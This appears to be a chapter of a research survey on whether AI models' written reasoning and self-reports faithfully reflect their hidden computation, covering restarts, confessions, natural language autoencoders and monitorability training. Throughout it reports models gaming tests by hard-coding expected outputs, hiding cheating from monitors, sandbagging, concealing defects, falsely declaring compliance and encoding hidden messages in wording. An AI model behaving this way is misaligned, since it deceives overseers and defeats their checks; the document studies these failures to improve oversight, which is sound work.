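In *The Markovian Thinker* (Aghajohari, Chitsaz and colleagues, 2025), a model writes up to about 8,000 tokens, then restarts with only the question, a short piece from the start of its reasoning and roughly the last 4,000 tokens. It isn't asked for a summary. The software clears the stored vectors, and the model rereads the surviving text. After training this way, a model with 1.5 billion parameters matched or beat one that had trained with its whole reasoning in view. The larger GPT-OSS 120B, with no training for this method, solved 161 graduate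 science questions with restarts and 159 without them.

Crosswords were harder. Restarts made little difference on 7-by-7 grids, but accuracy fell on 14-by-14 grids, as one would expect if the model lost words it had already filled in. The restart measurement is working as it should here, because the score drops when the text can't hold what the task requires.

The measurement is imperfect, though. Aghajohari and colleagues suggest that their model sometimes did better with restarts because models think more sharply over short texts, and such an effect could hide a real loss of information. The models in both designs can also still see the question, so they can redo some of the work.

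### Closing the route from question to answer

The Markovian training of Viteri and colleagues removes the question too. The model writes a chain of thought, usually 50 to 150 tokens long, and then has to predict the answer from that text alone. Its reward is

R = ln P(answer | text) − ln P₀(answer | text₀)

where P is the probability the model gives to the right answer, and P₀ is the probability an untrained copy gives after writing its own text₀. If these were 0.8 and 0.1, the reward would be ln 8, or about 2.1. A penalty discourages wording that the original model would have found unlikely.

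The training changed what the model wrote. When asked to add 15 numbers, the untrained copy gave general advice about adding step by step, while the trained model wrote out the running totals, from 1 + 47 = 48 to 683 + 78 = 761.

Viteri and colleagues compared this model with one that had the same training but could still see the question when answering. They then damaged both models' texts by deleting tokens, replacing characters or digits, or cutting off one end. The last column shows how many more percentage points of accuracy the text-only model lost.

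| Test | Question in view | Text alone | Extra loss from damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding 15 numbers | 97.0% | 98.0% | −1.5 |
| School science (ARC-Challenge) | 78.6% | 79.9% | 25.0 |
| Short word problems (SVAMP) | 43.3% | 42.3% | 11.2 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 63.3% | 57.1% | 5.3 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 68.7% | 55.5% | 4.4 |

Average accuracy falls only slightly, but accuracy on MMLU falls by 13 points. The last column fits the argument from need quite well. Both models depended on their text for long sums, where replacing 20% of its characters made about half of their right answers wrong, so hiding the question made no difference. On school science, a model that could still see the question could use it instead of the text.

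To check for private codes, Viteri and colleagues gave one model's texts to others. Text written by Llama also helped Mistral, Phi and the much older and weaker GPT-2 predict the answers to school mathematics problems. They take this as evidence that the texts were in ordinary language, since GPT-2 couldn't decode anything sophisticated. But the sample texts state the answer outright, as in "The answer is 761", so GPT-2 could have copied it. A test on Wikipedia articles avoids this problem, because the model read 200 tokens, wrote 50 and predicted the next 100, which were too many to fit in the text it wrote. Damaging the text hurt the text-only model more in this test too, and text written by Mistral helped Llama.

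The copying problem matters more for a model that reasons silently. Viteri and colleagues say that their constraint makes the text sufficient for the answer, but that the text may not show how the model computed it, since a model could work out the answer first and then write a plausible derivation. They think this unlikely, partly because their model can't solve hard problems while it reads the question. This is the argument from need again, and it fails for a model with enough silent steps. Such a model could write "The answer is 761" after any derivation and still meet the constraint. To constrain it, the software has to delete the hidden state before the model has computed the answer.

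### Blocking the shortcut only in training

Removing the question every time a model answers would be awkward in practice. In *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, Jia, Benton and Easley (2026) change only how the model is trained, not how it runs in use. One of their methods stops the answer from drawing directly on the prompt while the weight update is computed. Another, which worked best overall, lets only the positions in the written reasoning contribute directly to the update.

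In one test, they trained a small model on arithmetic problems that came with a professor's guess, which was right 75% of the time. Under ordinary training, the model learned to follow the guess and seldom mentioned it. All four of their methods made it mention the guess much more often. In another test, models had to repair faulty code but could earn the reward by storing the expected outputs of the visible tests in a table. After ordinary training, the models often did this but almost never mentioned it in their reasoning. Three of the methods got the models to mention the trick, though they kept using it.

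The openness also carried over to a situation absent from training. Jia and colleagues trained a model on mathematics without hints and then gave it wrong hints. It followed them about as often as an ordinarily trained model did, but its reasoning reflected the hint about 90% of the time. This is encouraging, although the largest model in these experiments had only 12 billion parameters.

With these methods, information can still reach the answer through silent reasoning, without appearing in the words. Even when the model can't use the prompt directly to produce its answer, it can use the vectors stored at the positions of the written reasoning, which it computed with access to the prompt. Viteri's design prevents this because the model reads the written reasoning again without the question.

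### What the next stretch doesn't need

Like other needed text, a summary can contain everything the model needs to continue and still leave out a motive.

Suppose a model is comparing two suppliers and picked up a preference for one of them in training. After reasoning silently, it writes that supplier B is cheaper once late deliveries are counted, and that the next step is to draft the recommendation. Both statements could be true, but they leave out the preference. A model restarted from this summary would write the same recommendation whether or not the summary mentioned the preference, so its accuracy after the restart can't reveal the omission.

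Restarts limit hidden schemes that take many steps to work out, because the model must pass part of any plan that takes more than k silent steps through a summary. It can lose a shorter plan at every restart and work it out again. For safety, k should be smaller than the number of steps in the plan we are worried about, but nobody knows how to measure that number for realistic plans.

### Information in the wording

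A summary can also contain information that a reader doesn't see in it. Researchers have studied this in concept bottleneck models, which first describe an input in terms people understand and then classify it using only that description. A model might decide whether a photographed bird has a hooked beak and webbed feet, then name the species from those features. The design is supposed to guarantee that the named features explain the result.

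In practice, the description often leaks extra information. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) gives an example with two yes-or-no concepts, where the right answer is yes if either is present. If the model reports each concept as a number between 0 and 1, it could report the first as 0.2 instead of 0 whenever the second is present. A person would read both 0 and 0.2 as no, but the classifier could use the 0.2 as a sign that the second concept is present.

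*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) explains that one sign of leakage is that accuracy can drop when a person enters a concept's true value, presumably because the correction erases the extra information the model had encoded there. Leaky models can also score higher than the true concepts would allow.

A more direct test pairs each training image with the concept labels of another image. The labels then hold no information about the image, so a model that used only their meaning should do no better than chance. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) used such tests and found no leakage in its own model, but strong leakage in another model that passed along continuous values.

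However, a low leakage score can be misleading. In *Measuring What Matters* (2026), one model scored close to zero because it predicted the label straight from the image and ignored its concepts. Its description contained no hidden information because the label didn't depend on it, just as an answer doesn't depend on a report written afterwards.

Words are less flexible than decimals, but they still leave plenty of room to hide information. If a summary has ten places where either of two synonyms would do, the choices can carry ten bits while every sentence remains true. Sheffield and colleagues suggest that a tight limit on length might encourage such codes, because the model has more reason to pack information into each token. They are unsure how strong this argument is.

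They also discuss a countermeasure in which another model paraphrases the text before the first one continues. If accuracy holds up, the exact wording probably didn't matter. Paraphrasing normally adds a lot of computation because it makes the stored vectors useless, but it adds little in a design that deletes those vectors anyway. The paraphraser has to be good enough to catch odd content, but a very capable one might cooperate with the model it is supposed to check.

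A text that allows a perfect restart may also be unreadable. Sheffield and colleagues imagine a system that translates its hidden vectors into long blocks of text and back again at every step. It would lose almost nothing at a restart, but people might not be able to understand the text, because training had shaped it to reproduce the vectors.

### The steps before the summary

Even when a summary is honest and readable, the model's later reasoning depends only on the results the summary passes on. In the squaring example, the 137 has to be right because the next stretch of reasoning starts from it. If the model adds that it got there by squaring four times, nothing depends on that claim, so it is still an after-the-fact report, even though the model needs the rest of the text.

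A designer could try to make the account of the method matter as well, for instance by having a fresh copy of the model follow it in writing and check that it gives the same result. This would catch a method that doesn't work. But Claude 3.5 Haiku's false account of how it added 36 and 59 would pass, because the method it described also gives 95.

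## Training a report to match the hidden reasoning

A developer can also train the model to report its reasoning accurately while leaving the answer independent of the report. A false report then lowers the model's reward during training but doesn't make the answer worse. How well this works depends on whether true reports earn more reward than false ones, and whether the model keeps reporting accurately outside the training conditions.

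### Rewarding honesty

In December 2025, OpenAI published a method it calls confessions. After answering, the model writes a second text in which it explains what a good answer should have achieved, whether its own answer did so, and any doubts or judgement calls it had. A judge model grades the confession only for honesty, and the grade doesn't affect the reward for the answer. A model that cheated therefore keeps the reward for its answer and gets more reward if it admits to cheating.

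In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain why they expect this to produce honesty even if the judge is easy to fool. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming problem properly and a 50% chance of tricking the grader. Cheating then earns a reward more often. When the model has to confess, a denial might also fool the judge half the time, but the model can instead simply point to the trick in its code. If the judge accepts such admissions more than half the time, confessing honestly earns a reward more often than denying the trick.

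To test this, they trained a model to write texts in which each sentence had a set number of words, and graded it with a deliberately weak judge that was bad at counting. The model learned to write "(12)" after a sentence whatever its real length, and the judge got worse at spotting failed answers as training went on. Yet the confessions, which the same judge graded, became more accurate, and by the end the model admitted its failures in nearly all of them.

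The training also carried over to tests unlike those it used. After training, a model that had misbehaved was more likely to admit that it had failed an objective, where before it had often only expressed uncertainty. The exception was a test of sandbagging (doing badly on purpose), in which the model learns that it won't be deployed if it scores above 50%. There, the model seemed to confess less often after training. In most of these cases it admitted giving wrong answers but didn't explain that it was trying to stay under the limit.

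A judge can check a confession in the word-count test by counting the words, but has nothing to compare a confession about silent reasoning with. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, falsely said that it added 36 and 59 by the familiar school method. If a judge accepted that account 90% of the time and the true but odd-sounding one 60% of the time (both numbers are invented), a reward for honesty would teach the model to give the false account.

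When a model confesses, it can still draw on the stored vectors from its silent reasoning, which might make the confession more accurate. To find out how much this helps, Barak and colleagues suggest testing whether a model confesses more accurately about its own answers than about another model's, but they hadn't run that test. They did find that confessions work for models that use no chain of thought, but such a model may just be finding errors by rereading its answer.

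In the first comparison of confessions with chains of thought, a monitor often did worse with the confession at detecting whether a hint or bias had influenced an answer. Rereading the answer doesn't help in these cases. A confession also covers only what its format requires, so it may miss a problem nobody thought of.

### Descriptions that must rebuild the hidden state

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) doesn't need a judge who knows the truth. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, build one from two copies of the model they want to study. The first copy, the verbaliser, receives a single hidden vector and describes it in a few short paragraphs of English. The second, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to produce the original vector. The verbaliser's reward is

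reward = −‖h − ĥ‖²

where h is the original vector and ĥ is the rebuilt one. To report their results, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use a separate score, the share of the variation among the original vectors that the rebuilt ones capture. It is 1 for perfect reconstruction and 0 for doing no better than always guessing the average vector. For three of Anthropic's Claude models, the scores reached 0.6 to 0.8.

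Of the designs in this section, this one comes closest to the constraint on reasoning a model must write down, although the original model doesn't use the description. If the description omits or misstates something the reconstructor relies on, the rebuilt vector gets worse, as measured against the model's real hidden state rather than someone's opinion of it.

There is good evidence that the descriptions contain real information. When Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", the description of its hidden state at the end of that line already mentioned a rabbit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the description, changing the rabbit to a mouse and adjusting related words, and rebuilt a vector from both the original and the edited description. They added the difference between the two vectors to the model's hidden state, and about half the time the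 model changed its rhyme accordingly.

Descriptions can also reveal things that are hard to see in the text the model is reading. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the open model Qwen3-8B had to identify hidden attributes of documents, such as the native language of someone writing an essay in English. For almost every wording of the question, it did better with a few NLA descriptions than with the document itself.

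NLAs seem to still work after small changes to the model they describe. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) found that they rebuild vectors from lightly retrained versions of a model almost as well as vectors from the original. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) used versions of a model that others had trained to hint at different secret words. The verbaliser had never been trained on any of these versions, yet it gave a different answer for each of three versions given the same text, so it can't just have been paraphrasing the text.

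### Why the description's words may mislead

Even a perfect reconstruction score doesn't guarantee that the verbaliser's words have their ordinary meaning. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) proves this with a relabelling argument. Suppose the verbaliser swapped the words "rabbit" and "mouse" everywhere, and the reconstructor swapped them back before reading. Every score would stay the same, but a person would read about the wrong animal.

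The descriptions are in plain English mostly because of how training starts. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both copies on another Claude model's summaries of text, then penalised the verbaliser for straying far from that style. Paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points or translating them into French made reconstruction only slightly worse, so they found little sign of a private code.

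*How robust are natural language autoencoders* describes training that starts instead from deliberately bad guesses, such as that a baking recipe is about dogs. According to Denamganaï, an NLA that started from implausible claims rebuilt vectors nearly as well as a normal one, although a judge found only about a tenth as many of its claims plausible. So the reward evidently does little to correct false claims.

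Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that even their normal NLAs make many false claims about the text the model is reading, and that the rate stays about the same throughout training. Deleting a true claim tends to hurt reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference is too noisy to identify which claims are false. False claims also affect reconstruction more when they are on roughly the right topic.

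In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue convincingly that this happens because a description only has to identify a vector. They imagine a description which claims that a state occurs with words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first claim might be enough to rebuild the vector. If so, the second could be false or missing without affecting the score.

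This matters most for claims about motives. In one training run, Claude Mythos Preview was told not to use macros, used one anyway, and added a line declaring that it hadn't. The NLA's descriptions presented this line as a trick to mislead a grader, a motive the model's own text never mentioned. That may well be true, and an overseer would want to know it. But a reader can only check the macro and the false declaration against the program, not the motive.

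Denamganaï tested how much a reader learns from the descriptions, using two open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B, and their public NLAs. In one test, a language model had to pick the true account of a conversation from among versions with one or two details changed. On a scale from 0% (no better than with shuffled evidence) to 100% (a perfect ranking), it scored 12% for Qwen and about 25% for Gemma when it read the descriptions, and 92% to 100% when it read the conversation itself. Readers were much better at matching descriptions to conversations, as one would expect if a description does more to identify a conversation than to explain it.

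A second test, closer to the purpose of a later report, checked whether NLA descriptions reveal when a hint caused a model's answer. The models answered multiple-choice questions with a hint and no chain of thought, and Denamganaï reran the questions without the hint to identify those cases. A simple classifier could detect them from the hidden vector, but the NLA descriptions never mentioned the hint, and monitors that read the descriptions recovered little of the information. An NLA for a larger model might do better.

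Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend reading the descriptions for themes, trusting claims more if they recur at several positions, and confirming them by other methods. This can work well. When an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian, the descriptions suggested that the model took the user for a native Russian speaker. That led the researchers to training data in which someone had translated the questions into English but not the answers. Šekrst and Geld object that there may be no other way to confirm a hidden goal in a real model, in which case an NLA can only raise suspicions.

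For similar reasons, Sheffield and colleagues don't count text as a readable step if training has strongly optimised it to encode hidden vectors. Putting an NLA in the middle of a silent calculation wouldn't turn the calculation into written reasoning by their standard.

### Decoding silent steps

*Think in Latent, Explain in Language* trains a model to translate its own continuous thoughts. Leaving out some averaging over tokens, the model minimises

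loss = −log P(answer | question, thoughts) − log P(written steps | thoughts)

The first term rewards the right answer. The second rewards the model for producing the worked solution that came with the problem, using its continuous thoughts but not the question. The thoughts must therefore contain enough to recover a solution, which Coconut does not require.

The extra term seems to help the model reason. A version with a billion parameters solved 42.5% of a set of school math problems with six continuous thoughts, compared with 30.8% for Coconut. The same base model solved 64.1% when it wrote more than 150 tokens of steps, but 10.3% when it could write only six tokens.

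The second term doesn't guarantee that the decoded steps are the calculation that produced the model's answer, and in one of the paper's examples they aren't. Tom's ship sails at 10 miles per hour from 1 to 4 pm and returns at 6 miles per hour, and the question is how long the return takes. The decoded steps are 4 − 1 = 3, 3 × 10 = 30 and 30 / 6 = 5, which is correct, but the model answered 2.

The training makes this sort of error likely, because the target for the decoded text is a correct solution rather than whatever the model did. The paper measured faithfulness by having GPT-4o score, from 0 to 1, how well the decoded steps for questions about images agreed with the model's answer. The best version averaged 0.53 when the answer was right and 0.24 when it was wrong. The paper takes this gap as a sign that the text reflects genuine reasoning. But if the text reflected the model's reasoning,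 it should lead to the wrong answer when the model gives one. A decoder that had only learned to produce textbook solutions would also agree with right answers more than with wrong ones.

Agreement was lower on unfamiliar material. One version's agreement averaged 0.45 on questions set aside from its training data and 0.21 on MathVista, a test of mathematics with images, although the two sets of questions also differ in other ways.

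Being able to decode a silent step doesn't show that the answer depends on it. Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*, studied models that reason in continuous thoughts and found that a simple linear formula could turn the thoughts into something close to the hidden states behind written steps. They then interfered with the thoughts and counted how often the answer changed:

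| Change | Answers that changed |
|---|---|
| Remove all continuous thoughts | 10.7% |
| Nudge an early thought towards a chosen answer | 21.5% to 24.1% |
| Replace the thoughts with those from another problem | 2.5% |
| Replace written steps with those from another problem | 95.0% |

The nudges show that the thoughts can affect the answer. Chang and colleagues also argue that the thoughts carry a reusable plan, because replacing them pushed the model towards the other problem's answer more often than replacing written steps did. But only 2.5% of answers changed, so the models can't have relied much on that plan. An accurate translation of these thoughts would usually describe something the answer didn't need.

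### Rewarding informative reasoning

Anwar and colleagues had proved that reasoning can help a monitor only if it contains information about the output that the prompt doesn't. In *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026), Anwar, Bakker and colleagues rewarded models for including that information.

For each prompt x, the model writes several pieces of reasoning z₁ to zₙ, each followed by an output o₁ to oₙ. The reward for the i-th pair is

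rᵢ = (1/|oᵢ|) × [ln P(oᵢ | x, zᵢ) − ln(average of P(oᵢ | x, zₖ) over all k)]

where |oᵢ| is the length of the output. Suppose there are four pieces of reasoning, and the model gives a one-token output a probability of 0.8 after the reasoning that led to it and 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 after the others. The average is 0.3, so the reward is ln(0.8 / 0.3), or about 0.98. If the output were equally likely after any of the four, the reward would be zero, since reading the reasoning would tell nobody which output was coming.

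A model could earn this reward with a private code. It might write about the weather whenever it was going to cheat, which would make cheating easy to predict for anyone who knew the code. Anwar and colleagues therefore penalise the model for outputs that the original model would have been unlikely to give after the same reasoning. They also concentrate the reward on the least informative reasoning, because otherwise the average could rise while the worst cases did not improve.

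They tried this on three models whose earlier training had made their reasoning less useful to a monitor. One was a small model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks and hide the cheating from a monitor.

| Further training | Cheated | Really solved | Cheating caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | 11.2% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| Full method | 26.6% | 48.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% |
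| Without the penalty on changed meanings | 10.7% | 20.7% | 54.5% | 20.1% |
| Reward for length only | 64.4% | 26.5% | 3.9% | 3.0% |

The monitor still missed most of the cheating, but it caught far more than before, and the last row shows that longer reasoning alone wouldn't have produced this increase. The model also cheated much less, though no part of the reward was about cheating. Most of this reduction came from the new reasoning. The old model would usually have written correct code too if it had been given that reasoning.

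Invented documents had taught another model to conceal product defects from customers and to expect a monitor. After the training, it denied defects in 24.5% of relevant cases, down from 55.6%, and the monitor caught 93.1% of the remaining denials, up from 39.5%.

The third model had learned to keep its reasoning short. The training recovered 56% of the lost monitorability on graduate science questions similar to those used in training. It recovered less on unfamiliar questions, with 42% on a broader knowledge test and 24% on competition mathematics. The model's reasoning kept most of its reduction in length.

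The new reasoning also seems to have been more faithful in the first two cases. Cutting it short changed the outputs more than before, and it matched what the model did more closely. The cheating model, for instance, had often described a general solution and then written a program that stored the expected test results. After training, its reasoning more often described the program it wrote. On three safety tests with a different model, the reasoning matched the model's behavior better but did not influence the output more.

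The method works because the reasoning comes before the output and can influence it. A later report is written after the answer, so merely repeating the answer would make the report as informative about it as any report could be. Written reasoning can also contain copied answers, but removing them hardly changed how easy the reasoning was to monitor. A developer could instead reward a later report for predicting the model's answers to similar questions, as in the prediction games described earlier. That would favour reports that are useful for prediction, but an outsider's guess can be nearly as useful.

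Even for written reasoning, the reward concerns what the model will do, and only indirectly why. In the case of the thyroid patients, reasoning that led clearly to the diagnosis could earn the full reward without acknowledging the influence of the patient's sex. The training also makes a model use its written reasoning more, but doesn't make it need that reasoning, so later training might undo the effect. Anwar and colleagues call for tests of whether the gains survive further training and deliberate evasion, particularly as models get better at working without written steps.

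### Checking whether the report and the decision share a cause

The preference experiments suggest a way to check a report without already knowing the truth. Atkinson and colleagues distinguish accurate reports from grounded ones, which come from the process they describe. The parts of the network that make a choice should also help produce a grounded report of it.

To test this, they trained 32 pairs of models to choose for the same characters. Both models in a pair chose well, but only one reported its preferences accurately. The preferences were stored in a small set of added weights, and the researchers estimated how much each part of those weights contributed to choosing and to reporting. If a is the list of contributions to choosing and b the list for reporting, the similarity is

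similarity = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

which is 1 if the two tasks rely on the same parts in the same proportions.

The averages, 0.34 and 0.08, probably differ because the inaccurate models assembled their reports before the necessary information had appeared. In the accurate models, choosing and reporting both relied most on layer 38 of 64. In the inaccurate ones, reporting still relied most on layer 38, but choosing relied most on layer 49. The researchers also switched on only the parts that mattered most for one task and tested the model on the other. They needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts to get the same effect in the accurate models than in the inaccurate ones.

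If this criterion holds up elsewhere, it could show that a report and a decision have a common cause, even when the report is in a language nobody can read. It can't yet do that for a single model, because the two groups' scores overlap. A model with a low score might also be what the researchers call a "correct confabulator", which reports accurately through some unrelated process. They consider a high score sufficient evidence of accuracy, but that seems too strong outside their experiment, because when Lindsey planted the concept of bread in Claude, it drew on a real internal state and still gave a false reason for it.

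The setting is also very simple, with five weighted features and a handful of added weights. The measurement may not work as a training reward, because models trained to score well on it might come to share parts between the two tasks without reporting any more accurately.

When Atkinson and colleagues let the 32-billion-parameter model write out its reasoning first, the early drop in the accuracy of its reports largely disappeared. This side result comes from a single training run, but it fits the argument from need because it suggests that a model can describe its preferences better when it can work them out in writing.

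### Proofs that need no report

Some answers can be checked without knowing how the model reached them. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used Claude in November 2026 to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

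Lean's check would have come out the same if Claude had found the key ideas silently, by luck or by a method it couldn't describe. A false step makes a Lean proof fail, just as a false step usually spoils the answer when a model has to write its reasoning down. But the steps in the file are the ones needed to prove the theorem, and Claude may have found them in another order or for other reasons. Lean couldn't check Claude's account of how it came up with an idea.

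Developers could use proofs in the same way for some practical work. A model that writes a program could also supply a proof that the program meets its specification, and the proof would hold even if the model had reasoned silently or was trying to cause harm. But the proof would cover only what the specification covers. If the specification doesn't forbid sending customers' data to a stranger, a program that does so can still meet it.

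Much of what people want from a report has no specification. In the example of the two suppliers, someone could verify that supplier B is cheaper once late deliveries are counted and still not know whether that was why the model recommended it.
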